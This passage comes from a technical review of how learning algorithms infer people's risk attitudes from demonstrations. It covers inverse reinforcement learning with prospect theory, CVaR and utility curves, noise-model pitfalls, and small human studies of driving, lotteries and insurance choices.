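4. Use these sensitivities to find the direction that raises the likelihood fastest, and take a step that way.
5. Repeat until the likelihood stops improving.

Step 3 is the hardest. In the single decision above, raising the weight on bad surprises from 2.02 to 2.12 increases the value of following closely from 2.00 to 2.10. In a longer task, the same change also alters the value of every later state, so the sensitivities depend on one another. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these sensitivities solve a recursive equation much like the one for Q, and that repeated updating finds them except at isolated kinks. Their proof excludes the standard prospect-theory curve, which becomes infinitely steep at zero when an exponent is below 1, so they shift the curve slightly to make the slope finite. This also speeds up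 the computation. Because the search may stop at a local maximum, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

### Tests on simulated agents

In the first test, an agent moves across a grid in which some squares carry a penalty and others give a small reward. It goes in the intended direction 93% of the time and slips in each of the seven other directions 1% of the time. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated agents with five sets of preferences, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and gave the learner 1,000 recorded paths from each. When the learner used the same family of curves as the agent, its action probabilities differed from the agent's by an average of 1 to 5 percentage points for the two prospect-theory curves and less than 0.3 points for the exponential curve, which has only one parameter.

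They then deliberately fitted the wrong family, an exponential curve, to 10,000 paths from an agent with a prospect-theory curve. The average error was 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the right family. An exponential curve bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot describe an agent that is cautious about gains and gambles on losses. The fitted model still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so a check on that path alone would have missed the mistake.

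Halving the error took roughly four times as many paths, which is about what theory predicts. However, the theoretical bound applies to each state separately and is weak for states the agent seldom visits, which are often the dangerous ones when the demonstrator is careful.

The second test concerns a passenger who can accept a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. Prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, D.C. When the price multiplier was at its lowest level, it stayed there in the next three-minute interval 88% of the time, compared with 55% when it was at its highest level. The passengers were simulated, like the agents on the grid, and the learner again matched their choices to within about 1.3 percentage points on average. Ratliff and Mazumdar give conflicting descriptions of whether more risk-averse passengers are more likely to take the ride.

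Both tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover the behaviour of agents that follow the model it assumes. They mostly measure how well the behaviour matches in the environment where the demonstrations were given. Different parameters could produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour in other environments. The learner also had access to the costs throughout.

### A curve applied to the total

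Lazzati and Metelli apply the curve to the total cost of the whole trip, so what the driver does now can depend on what the trip has already cost. In their example, a traveller who can take a certain €50 or gamble on €150 may well gamble if they already have €1,000 and take the €50 if they don't. Ratliff and Mazumdar's demonstrator would choose the same way in both cases, because in their model the choice depends only on the current state.

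Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step problem in which the best policy that ignores the running total falls short of the optimum by 0.5, on a utility scale from 0 to 4. A learner that ignores the running total can also misjudge a demonstrator's preferences. Suppose half of a driver's trips begin with roadworks that cost 50, and the driver keeps the gap on trips without roadworks but follows closely on trips with them. A learner that records only the car ahead finds that the driver keeps the gap half of the time and, under the Boltzmann model, concludes that the driver is indifferent between keeping the gap and following closely.

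The usual remedy is again to add the running total to the state. The planner then assigns zero reward at every step before the end and applies u to the final total, so standard planning methods work.

The difficulty is the number of possible totals. If each of ten steps can have any of ten costs, there can be up to ten billion cost sequences to add up. Lazzati and Metelli round every cost to the nearest multiple of a small unit. With costs between 0 and 1 and a unit of 0.01, a ten-step trip has only about 1,000 possible totals, and rounding changes a total by at most 0.05.

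### Testing a curve and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli score a candidate curve by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result under it. If the curve measures utility, the score is the highest achievable expected utility minus the demonstrator's. If it measures disutility, the score is the demonstrator's expected disutility minus the lowest achievable. A score of zero means the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the curve, and a higher score means the curve is less compatible with that behaviour.

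Take the driver who keeps the gap on trips without roadworks and follows closely after them. Every curve here has u(0) = 0 and u(150) = 150, since 150 is the most a trip can cost:

| Candidate | Demonstrator's expected badness | Lowest achievable | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 26.5 | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| Power curve, k = 1.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Power curve, k = 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
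| Power curve, k = 3 | 3.50 | 3.12 | 0.38 |

A risk-neutral driver would never keep the gap, and a driver with k = 3 would keep it even after roadworks. Both middle curves fit the demonstrations perfectly, and demonstrations in a single environment generally leave this ambiguity.

CATY-UL, the first of Lazzati and Metelli's two algorithms, estimates this score from data. It uses the recorded trips to estimate how often the demonstrator ends up with each total, and averages the candidate curve over those totals. It then plans the best policy under the same curve, using transition probabilities estimated by sampling the environment. It subtracts the demonstrator's average from the best policy's, adds up the differences over all environments, and accepts the curve if the sum is below a chosen threshold.

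The threshold lets the method tolerate mistakes. Suppose the driver has k = 1.2 but forgets to keep the gap on one in ten trips without roadworks. The correct curve then scores about 0.004 and the risk-neutral curve 0.45, so a threshold of 0.01 still separates them. With the pruning method for envelopes, a single lapse could have made the estimate permanently wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli prove an upper bound on the data CATY-UL needs to classify a curve correctly with high probability, unless the curve's score is within a margin ε of the threshold. For a single curve, the number of demonstrations grows with the square of the task's length and the square of the number of environments, and it quadruples when ε is halved. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the learner only needs the distribution of total reward from the demonstrations. But the number of samples from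 the environment grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, and with the fourth power of the task's length.

Classifying a whole family of curves at once takes much more data. Halving ε then requires 16 times as many demonstrations, and the number of environment samples needed grows with the square of the number of states. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road.

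TRACTOR-UL, the second algorithm, finds a utility curve instead of testing one. It starts with a guess, plans the best policy under it, and compares how often that policy and the demonstrator reach each total. It lowers the utility of totals that the planned policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of totals that it produces less often. It then moves the result to the nearest curve that has the right endpoints, never falls, and is nowhere too steep. This is projected gradient descent on the incompatibility score.

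One step gives a curve that explains our driver's behavior perfectly. Suppose the learner stores the curve at losses of 0, 2, 4 and so on, starts from the risk-neutral line, uses a step size of 3 and allows slopes of up to 2. The risk-neutral policy follows closely on every trip, so it never loses a total of 2, while the demonstrator does on half of all trips. The step therefore lowers the badness of losing 2 from 2 to 0.5. The risk-neutral policy loses a total of 100 on 0.5% of trips, so the badness of losing 100 rises by 0.015.

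However, it explains the driver's behavior by making small losses negligible, and it adds almost no information about the crash. A driver with this curve would refuse to give up 4 for the gap, whereas the equally compatible driver with k = 2 would give up as much as 10. Each learning step changes the value assigned to a total in proportion to how often that total occurs, so the values for rare totals with very large losses hardly move from the learner's initial guess. That guess then largely determines what the estimate implies about disasters.

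Lazzati and Metelli prove that the average of all the curves TRACTOR-UL passes through comes close to compatibility if the algorithm takes enough steps. The number of steps needed can grow with the fourth power of both the task's length and the number of environments. In their simulations, adding environments increased the number of steps needed, while adding states only made each step take longer. With one environment, very large step sizes of around 100 worked best, probably because so many curves were compatible. With several environments, smaller step sizes could work better.

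### Fitting prospect theory

Expected utility and distortion measures each have one unknown curve, and prospect theory has two. If the costs are known, an expected utility is a weighted sum of values of u, and a distortion measure is a weighted sum of values of h. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-likelihood of single decisions is then concave, so it has no false peaks and a standard solver finds the best curve. Prospect theory multiplies the values of one curve by the values of the other, so a solver may stop at a false peak, and with some data the two curves cannot be separated.

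Consider choices between a sure loss s and a chance p of losing L. The person is indifferent when s^a = w(p) × L^a, where a is the exponent and w is the weighting curve, or equivalently when

s/L = w(p)^(1/a)

These choices reveal only the combination on the right. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a sure loss of 2.55. The same is true for someone with a = 1 who gives the 1% chance a weight of 2.55%, and for someone with a = 0.7 and a weight of 7.7%. Changing L doesn't help separate a from w, because s/L stays the same. Changing p helps only if the analyst assumes a formula for w, and the estimate of a then depends on that formula.

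A prospect with two different losses distinguishes the two people. Suppose each will lose 50, with a 1% chance of losing 100 instead. The person with Tversky and Kahneman's figures would pay 1.90 to remove the risk of the larger loss, and the person with a = 1 would pay 1.28.

Estimating loss aversion also requires choices that mix losses and gains. If the weights on the two chances are equal, someone with λ = 2.25 and a = 0.88 would accept a gamble with even chances of losing 100 and winning some other amount only if that amount were at least 251. So would someone with λ = 2.51 and a = 1. The analyst therefore has to measure a before interpreting the estimate of λ.

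Ratliff and Mazumdar fit the value curve but not a weighting curve, and note that with only two possible events their model can also capture distorted probabilities. In the car-following example, the driver who gives bad surprises 2.02 times the weight of good ones acts as if the 1% chance of a crash were 2%. A driver who weighs good and bad surprises equally but doubles small probabilities would act the same. The two explanations can be distinguished when losses are likely. The first driver would treat a 90% chance of a loss as about 95%, while Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve gives it a weight of about 77%. If the demonstrations contain only rare hazards, they can't show which curve explains the driver's behavior.

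### When more risk aversion looks like less

All of these fits need a model of mistakes, and the usual one is the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust derive it by adding an independent random shock to the value of each option and assuming the person chooses the option with the highest total. In an expected-utility model, this can go wrong in a way that is easy to miss, because the shocks are measured in units of utility, and those units change meaning whenever the utility curve changes.

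*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that this can make a more risk-averse person more likely to choose the riskier option. The following example restates one from their 2015 working paper in terms of losses. Someone with $60 can either lose $55 for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $59 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses $53.10 on average, so a risk-neutral person prefers it.

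Let the utility of having x dollars left be x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Anyone with ω above about 0.19 should choose the sure loss. The third column below gives the chance of that choice under the Boltzmann model with σ = 1:

| Risk aversion ω | Sure loss as bad as the gamble | Chance of the safe choice, noise on utility | Chance of the safe choice, noise on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
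| 0 | $53.10 | 13% | 41% |
| 0.32 | $56.10 | 67% | 56% |
| 0.75 | $58.10 | 78% | 75% |
| 2 | $58.90 | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | $59.00 | 56% | Over 99% |

The values in the second column increase from top to bottom, as they should. Those in the third rise to 78% and then fall back toward 50%. When ω is high, the utility curve is nearly flat above $1, so the difference in utility between having $1 and $5 left shrinks while the noise stays the same size. An observer who sees the safe choice two-thirds of the time can't tell whether ω is 0.32 or 2. As long as σ stays at 1, someone who makes the safe choice 95% of the time gets an estimate of 0.75, however risk-averse they are.

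Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, for power and exponential utility and for any independent noise of this kind. Larger payoffs make it worse. Using data from an experiment with 253 people, they estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the Boltzmann model and 0.75 with a model without the flaw. The gap was largest for the most risk-averse participants, whose risk aversion a learner would most need to estimate correctly, with estimates of 1.46 and 1.87.

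The same mismatch occurs in the opposite direction for the cost curve z^k in the car-following example, where units of badness grow with k instead of shrinking. With σ = 1, the chance of keeping the gap is 27% at k = 1, 55% at k = 1.2 and 99.9% at k = 1.5. The chance never falls as k rises, but k now controls both caution and consistency, so a driver who is only mildly risk-averse and rarely makes mistakes would look strongly risk-averse.

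### Remedies for the noise model

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to put the noise on the risk parameter. In this random parameter model, a person's ω varies a little from choice to choice, and each time the person picks the best option for the current value. With a threshold of 0.19 and logistic noise, the chance of the safe choice is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(ω − 0.19)))

where m sets how steady the person is. The last column of the table uses m = 2. The chance now always rises with ω, so each frequency corresponds to one level of risk aversion once m is known.

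This model cannot account for outright mistakes. If one option is better at every level of risk aversion, the model gives the other a probability of zero, so observing that choice even once rules out every value of ω. An analyst can avoid this by adding a small chance that the person chooses at random. The model also needs more computation in long tasks, because the learner has to plan for many values of ω instead of one.

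Apesteguia, Ballester and others (2024) introduce a random discounted expected utility model of both risk and time preferences, for demonstrators who differ in patience as well as caution.

Another remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula but value each option in units of cost. With σ = 1, the formula then gives a probability of choosing the safe option that rises steadily from 13% to 98% over the second column of the table. CVaR, the entropic risk measure and Ratliff and Mazumdar's Q values are already in units of cost, so they avoid the problem whenever one option is certain. The problem can return if both options are risky, because an extremely cautious person values any two gambles with the same worst outcome almost equally, and the model then predicts that they will choose each about half the time.

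Economists disagree about how much the problem matters in practice. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, point out that analysts usually estimate the noise level together with risk aversion. If the utility differences in all tasks shrink by the same factor, a lower noise estimate cancels the change. Distortions can arise when some tasks have much larger utility differences than others and the model assumes the same noise level for all of them. In their simulations with standard lottery tasks, letting the noise level differ between groups of tasks made the estimates stable again.

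That takes less work than changing the whole model, but it needs several tasks of each kind. In the table's single choice, ω = 0.75 and σ = 1.8 also produce a frequency of 67%. Driving data raise the same difficulty, since near misses and minor delays have very different stakes, which makes a single σ for both hard to defend.

### When the costs are unknown too

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows the costs, and leave estimating the costs and the utility function together for future work. This is especially difficult in total-cost models, because the enlarged state contains the running total, which the learner can't compute without knowing the costs. The learner would have to record the full history of states and actions instead, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the task. If the demonstrations include moments without uncertainty, the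 learner can avoid this problem by estimating the costs from those moments first.

Other researchers have changed the model to make joint estimation possible. Lazzati and Metelli describe a 2024 preprint by Cao, Wu and Xu that gives conditions under which behaviour in continuous time identifies two utility functions and how the demonstrator discounts the future. The utility functions in the preprint's model apply to each moment's reward instead of the total reward, so the demonstrator does not become more or less cautious after a run of losses.

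A Bayesian method can sample many of the utility functions that fit the demonstrations, whereas TRACTOR-UL returns only one. In 2001, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit started from a prior distribution over utility functions and sampled from those that fitted choices observed in decision trees, which have costs only at the end. Such a sample would show how much the compatible curves differ in the utility they assign to a large loss. If the demonstrations contain no such loss, those differences come almost entirely from the prior.

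Shah and colleagues took the most general approach in 2019, training a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, including any biases. In principle, the network can represent any attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli object that it needs many demonstrations, often from several environments, and doesn't produce a curve that an analyst could inspect or apply to another task.

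## Checking the estimate against human behaviour

Simulated demonstrators follow the model the analyst gives them, but people may not follow any of the models. An analyst can check an estimate by fitting it to some of a person's choices and seeing how well it predicts the rest. The studies that have tried something like this with people are small, and they differ in whether participants knew the odds and whether they had anything real to lose.

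### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues gave ten people a steering wheel and pedals and asked them to follow a simulated lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the simulation picked the lead car's next manoeuvre at random, with a 30% chance each of continuing as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The participants knew the list of manoeuvres and that their own driving had no effect on the lead car, but nobody told them the probabilities.

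Each person drove for about a minute to get used to the simulator, another minute to supply training data, and a third to supply test data. Everyone faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, which makes the drivers comparable but means a quirk in the sequence would affect all ten results. Singh and colleagues cut the test drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and predicted the driver's path in each. They measured the error as the difference between the predicted and actual distance to the leader, averaged over the possible driver actions the model predicted.

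For comparison, they fitted a risk-neutral model to the same training data. It estimated the same six cost weights, looked two manoeuvres ahead and allowed for Boltzmann noise, but it used the expected cost under the true probabilities instead of a risk measure.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten drivers. The reduction in error ranged from 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. Singh and colleagues examined three of the drivers in detail:

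| Driver | Inferred view of the leader | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Braking is 50–85% likely, acceleration is unlikely | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Ambiguity-averse | Braking is very unlikely, acceleration could be likely or unlikely | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| Near-neutral | No clear bias or ambiguity | 2.6% | −0.3% |

The cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average and often slowed down in advance, while the near-neutral driver stayed about three car lengths behind. The two models should agree for a risk-neutral driver because the risk-sensitive model includes the risk-neutral one as a special case.

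The ambiguity-averse driver is harder to interpret. This person also braked early, which Singh and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about whether the leader would accelerate. But an accelerating leader widens the gap, so it is not obvious why that possibility would make someone brake. The fitted envelope helped predict this driver's behaviour, but it may not describe what worried the driver.

The risk-sensitive model did worse than the risk-neutral model in a few places. It was slightly worse at predicting the near-neutral driver's speed, and about 3% worse at predicting another driver's sideways position and speed. It also did clearly worse in four of the cautious driver's 51 segments, mostly because it predicted too much braking or too little acceleration. The cars were five or six car lengths apart in all four. In one segment where they were less than four car lengths apart, it assigned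 a probability of about 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model gave more weight to paths that would have closed the gap further. The model's greater accuracy when a crash was more likely is encouraging, but this example is a single moment in one person's drive.

### Risk aversion or mistaken odds?

The comparison gave the risk-sensitive model an advantage unrelated to risk attitude. That model's eight offsets let it change the manoeuvre probabilities to suit each driver, whereas the risk-neutral model had to use probabilities that the drivers had never seen. If a driver was risk-neutral but thought the leader braked half the time, only the risk-sensitive model could represent that belief.

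The cautious driver's envelope fits this explanation rather well. If someone knows the true odds and is merely risk-averse, the envelope should contain the true distribution, as it always does for CVaR. This driver's range for the probability that the leader brakes, 50–85%, excludes the true figure of 30%. Taken literally, it describes someone who is too optimistic about any cost that arises when the leader doesn't brake. However, driving data often provide little information about the lower limit of an envelope, so the exclusion of 30% could also be an artefact of the fit.

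Drivers are unlikely to have formed such a belief through bad luck. The leader made about 40 manoeuvres in the training minute, and with a 30% chance of braking each time, the chance of 20 or more brakes is below 1%. But drivers don't count brakes, and they may remember a close call better than an uneventful stretch of road. The model's training data also came from the minute when the drivers were still learning about the leader, but the model assumed that their envelopes stayed fixed.

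A better baseline would be a risk-neutral model with fitted beliefs. For each driver, it would estimate one probability distribution over the four manoeuvres, which adds three free parameters. If this model predicted the test drive as well as the full envelope, risk or ambiguity aversion wouldn't be needed to explain the improvement. Any further gain from the envelope would be evidence for one or the other. Singh and colleagues published their data and code, so this comparison wouldn't require new participants.

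The comparison needs situations in which different outcomes are the bad one. In the earlier two-outcome example, the ideal gap was 4 if the leader braked and 0 if it kept its speed, and braking added an extra cost of 12. Suppose that in a second situation the extra 12 arises when the leader keeps its speed. The true chance of braking is 30%:

| Driver | Gap when braking is the costly outcome | Gap when keeping speed is the costly outcome |
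|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, correct belief | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risk-neutral, believes braking is 50% likely | 2 | 2 |
| Risk-averse, envelope from 20% to 50% | 2 | 0.8 |

In the first situation, the mistaken driver and the risk-averse driver choose the same gap. In the second, the risk-averse driver worries that the leader will keep its speed and moves closer, while the mistaken driver keeps the same gap. No single belief can produce both of the risk-averse driver's choices. The simulator has a similar contrast, since the leader's braking is the main danger when the cars are close and its acceleration is the main nuisance when the follower has already fallen behind.

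A crash in the simulator hurt nobody, which is a separate problem that fitted beliefs would not solve. Participants avoided crashes because they were instructed to, and each had to decide how much avoiding them mattered. A person who keeps six car lengths in the simulator may be a cautious driver or a conscientious participant.

### Fifteen people who knew the odds

Lazzati and Metelli removed the uncertainty about probabilities by giving their 15 participants a complete description of the task. A player starts on the second of four levels and makes five decisions. At the starting level, one action pays €30 and keeps the player there. Another pays €60 but has a one-in-five chance of sending the player down a level. The third pays nothing but has a one-in-three chance of moving the player up a level. The first two actions pay €100 and €200 at the third level, and €500 and €1,000 at the top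 level.

Lazzati and Metelli asked about 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far, and filled in the rest from the closest answers. The choices of ten participants depended on what they had already earned. Inconsistent answers would produce the same result, though, so asking each question twice would help distinguish the two. The participants were also members of the researchers' lab, and the money was hypothetical.

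The same people answered eight standard-gamble questions, with sure amounts between €10 and €2,000 and a top prize of €5,000. This gave every participant a personal utility curve from single lotteries, which Lazzati and Metelli could then compare with the person's choices in the five-step task. They scored each curve by the share of the achievable expected utility that the participant gave up, so a lower score means a better match:

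| Utility curve for money | Average share given up |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Participant's own curve from the lotteries | 22% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

The personal curves did better than the straight line for 10 of the 15 participants. But a square-root curve, the same for everybody, did better than the personal curves for 12 of the 15. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude toward a single lottery to a sequence of five decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this simple task.

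The score itself also favours the square root. Suppose a participant chose a certain €75 over a certain €150. The choice involves no risk, yet it loses 50% of the achievable utility under the straight line, 29% under the square root and 75% under the square. A curve that flattens out makes every shortfall look smaller. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse. A better test would fit each curve to some of a person's answers and count how many of the others it predicts.

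Two participants matched all four curves almost perfectly, including both the risk-averse and the risk-seeking curves, so their answers contain almost no information about their attitude to risk. This was the case even though the participants knew the odds and the researchers knew the payoffs.

### Robots that expect people to be cautious

The studies so far test whether a model describes people. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) also tests whether a robot works better with people if it expects them to avoid risk. It models risk attitude using cumulative prospect theory with Boltzmann noise, and compares this with a Boltzmann model based on expected reward.

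The first study asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. One version of the question did not give the probability, another stated it, and a third reported how many earlier drivers had met a red light, such as 19 out of 380. Some questions had an eight-second time limit.

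Most participants chose to stop however Kwon and colleagues varied the information, the time and the risk. When the risk was 5%, stopping was the worse option on average. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants picked the better option in 93% of control questions where one option was much better on average.

In the version with a stated 5% chance, unlike in the driving simulator, a participant who reads and accepts the figure can't be stopping because of a mistaken belief about the odds. The stakes are less clear, since people may dislike running a red light because it is dangerous and illegal, whatever the size of the ticket. A risk-neutral person who felt that way would stop too.

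Kwon and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted and actual share of each choice. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, prospect theory and a Boltzmann model based on expected reward fitted equally well. At 5%, prospect theory fitted much better. This was almost bound to happen, because the Boltzmann model fails whenever a majority picks the option with the lower expected reward, and prospect theory has enough free parameters to match almost any majority. The researchers scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, so the result shows that people departed from expected reward but not that prospect theory predicts new choices.

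The second study replaced the traffic light with cups. Participants could build a stable tower worth 20 points, or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower. The unstable tower's expected score was 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, so they gave up only one point on average. Slight risk aversion, modelled as a power curve for points with an exponent just below 0.97, would explain that choice, but so would a belief that the unstable tower stood 19% of the time instead of 20%. Participants had learned about the odds from five videos of the unstable tower, one of which showed it standing. Because the difference in expected points is so small, the result can't distinguish risk aversion from a slight misjudgement of the odds.

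Ten people then built towers beside a real robot arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that used expected reward reached for the cups of the unstable tower and got in their way. The robot that used prospect theory predicted that people would choose the stable tower, and its partners finished sooner. Its arm also travelled less far, although this difference was borderline with so few people.

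This is direct evidence that a robot can benefit from expecting cautious choices. But a robot that always expected the most common choice would have reached for the same cups, so this doesn't show that the robot needs to infer anyone's risk attitude. Estimating each person's risk attitude would be useful only if it identified in advance the people who preferred the unstable tower.

### Insurance choices with real money

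Insurance data make up for two weaknesses of the laboratory studies, because the money is real and people make these choices anyway. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and lowering it raises the premium. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim and pays $30 more to lower its deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible saves the household 0.05 × $250 = $12.50 on average. To justify the $30, the household would have to give the 5% chance a weight of at least 12%.

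A curved utility function could also explain the choice, but it would imply absurd behaviour elsewhere. With an exponential curve, β would have to be about 0.0025 per dollar, and the same household would then pay about $8,800 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $10,000.

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) used people's insurance deductible choices to estimate a model that allows for both utility curvature and the overweighting of small probabilities. They found that people gave small probabilities far too much weight, and that this was important in explaining their risk aversion. The finding held when they let preferences vary between people. In a working-paper version, which used data on households' car and home insurance, the curvature of the utility function had only a small effect.

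The reason people overweight small probabilities is less certain. Barseghyan and colleagues noted in a 2011 draft that the data identify how people distort probabilities, but can't separate loss aversion from probability weighting without strong assumptions about the shape of each. In the published version, they show that two leading theories of loss aversion and disappointment can't explain the distortion on their own, and conclude that probability weighting has a key role.

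Mistaken beliefs could still produce the same choices. A household that thinks it has a 12% chance of making a claim will pay the extra $30 even if it is risk-neutral. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues acknowledge in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, even under expected utility, people's attitudes toward risk may differ because of their utility curves or their beliefs. So the ambiguity in the simulator study remains even when the stakes are real.

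A wider choice of insurance plans might help separate people's risk preferences from how risky they are. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, show how to do this using only people's choices from menus of plans, without needing claims data or assuming that people's beliefs are accurate.

Expected utility suggests one way in which a menu could do this. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a small range, so curvature hardly affects what someone will pay to avoid a small loss, but a mistaken belief affects small and large losses in the same proportion. Here is what three households would pay to avoid a true 5% chance of each loss:

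| Household | Loss of $100 | Loss of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve, β = 0.001, correct belief | $5.24 | $277 |
| Risk-neutral, believes the chance is 13.9% | $13.90 | $278 |
| CVaR with α = 0.36, correct belief | $13.90 | $278 |

Only the small loss distinguishes the first two households. Neither loss distinguishes the last two, because CVaR multiplies every rare loss by the same factor. So if people distort probabilities as Barseghyan and colleagues describe, comparing small and large deductibles won't be enough, and the analyst will have to measure people's beliefs or tell them the odds.

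### What a risk-neutral model gets wrong

Leaving out risk attitude may worsen predictions only a little, as it did for most of the ten drivers, but it can change the inferred costs much more. For the ambiguity-averse driver, Singh and colleagues' risk-neutral model gave nearly as much weight to coming dangerously close to the leader (0.19) as to falling behind (0.23), while the risk-sensitive model gave them weights of 0.07 and 0.64. Relative to falling behind, coming too close therefore looked about seven times as important in the risk-neutral model as in the risk-sensitive one.

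For the cautious driver, the ratio instead fell by roughly half. This driver rarely came close enough to the leader for that weight to matter, so the estimate may not mean much. The other weights hardly differed between the two models, although the prediction error fell by 22%. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs can't replace a risk measure. Their comparison supports that, but it leaves open whether adjusting the beliefs could.

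Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far the inferred costs can be from the true ones when the learner's model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. They measure the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 when both cost functions rank all policies in the same order, and they regard 0.5 as very large. (They work with rewards, but the results are the same for costs.)

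Most of their results are negative. If the learner has slightly wrong transition probabilities, the common models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error is. This is because many cost functions that lead to the same behaviour under one set of probabilities lead to different behaviour under another. Suppose a driver who follows closely has a 1% chance of a crash, and we add 99,000 to the cost of a crash and subtract 1,000 from the cost of every trip without one. The expected changes cancel out, because 0.01 × 99,000 and 0.99 × 1,000 are both 990, so a risk-neutral driver behaves as before. If the chance is really 1.1%, the same changes raise the expected cost of following closely by about 100. A learner that assumes 1% can't rule out the altered costs.

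The models that Skalse and Abate name, which assume optimal, Boltzmann or maximum-entropy behaviour, are all risk-neutral. Some of their theorems apply more widely, and one can check the conditions of each against a risk-averse demonstrator:

| What the learner gets slightly wrong | What the theorem says | Does it extend to models with risk aversion? |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's policy | No continuous model guarantees a distance below 1 | Yes, for example to a coherent risk measure with Boltzmann noise |
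| The discount factor | No guarantee below 0.5 | Yes, if the model uses a nested coherent measure |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee below 0.5 | No, because moving costs between outcomes matters to a risk-averse person |

The first row is easiest to understand for a demonstrator who hardly cares what happens. Such a person behaves almost like someone with the opposite preferences who also hardly cares, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. The second row extends to nested coherent measures because they are translation invariant. The theorem requires a model that is unaffected by a penalty the demonstrator incurs at one step and recovers at the next, and translation invariance gives these measures that property.

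The third row still matters for the cautious driver. If this driver was risk-neutral but misjudged the odds, the theorem applies directly to a risk-neutral learner that uses the true odds. If the driver was risk-averse, a more general theorem applies. It implies that a Boltzmann learner can safely ignore risk aversion only if some cost function close to the true one would make a risk-neutral person act the same way. The earlier example of failing brakes shows how this can go wrong. Skalse and Abate don't work out how often this happens with risk-averse people.

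These theorems describe the worst case, not the typical error. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner may do better if it considers fewer cost functions. Singh and colleagues narrowed the set by choosing six features in advance and requiring non-negative weights, which rules out the altered costs in the example above. But this helps only if the remaining set includes the driver's true cost function.

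### A checklist for validation

A good fit to one drive or one questionnaire doesn't show that an analyst has measured a risk attitude. These checks would make the claim more convincing:

1. Test the estimate on stakes that were not in the training data. A model fitted to small losses should predict choices about losses ten times as large. This also helps to choose between a coherent measure and an exponential curve, which disagree about how caution changes with the stakes. Singh and colleagues' test drive had the same stakes as the training drive.
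2. Change the probabilities and tell people the new ones. Suppose the leader's chance of braking falls from 30% to 10%. For a driver who uses CVaR with α = 0.4, the highest probability in the envelope falls from 75% to 25%. An envelope with fixed limits contains no rule for how it should move, so it would predict no change at all.
3. Compare the estimate with a risk-neutral model that has fitted beliefs, and with a model that always predicts the most common choice. Beating the first would show that the risk measure does more than correct the odds. Beating the second would show that it captures differences between people.
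4. Repeat the measurement on another day. The participants in Chen and colleagues' simulator tended to change their driving style between sessions. If one person's estimates vary as much from day to day as estimates vary between people, they describe the session more than the person.
5. Try the estimate in another domain. Lazzati and Metelli came closest to this when they took curves from lotteries and applied them to a longer task, but both involved hypothetical money and the same group of people. A stricter test would use someone's insurance choices to predict how closely they follow other cars. If it fails, a learner that is meant to drive should learn about risk from driving.

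## Turning demonstrations into a cautious policy

A car that drives for someone needs a policy, not just an estimate of that person's attitude to risk. The most direct approach is to infer the costs and the risk measure, as Singh and colleagues do, and give both to a planner. The car's caution then comes from the demonstrator, and any errors in the estimate carry over into the policy. Other methods never estimate a risk attitude. Some copy the demonstrator's behaviour or its results, and others learn only the costs and let the designer decide how cautious the policy should be. That choice is easy to overlook because it may be only the value of one parameter.

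### Why matching averages is not enough

Suppose a demonstrator has a loss of 10 on every trip, while a copy has no loss on 95% of trips and a loss of 200 on the other 5%. Both average 10, so a learner that compares only averages would accept the copy. But CVaR at α = 0.05, the average loss over the worst 5% of trips, is 10 for the demonstrator and 200 for the copy.

Most imitation learning algorithms train a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour by matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of state and action occurs. This also matches the average cost under any cost function, because the average depends only on how often each cost arises. It may not match the tail of the cost distribution, which also depends on which costs occur on the same trip.

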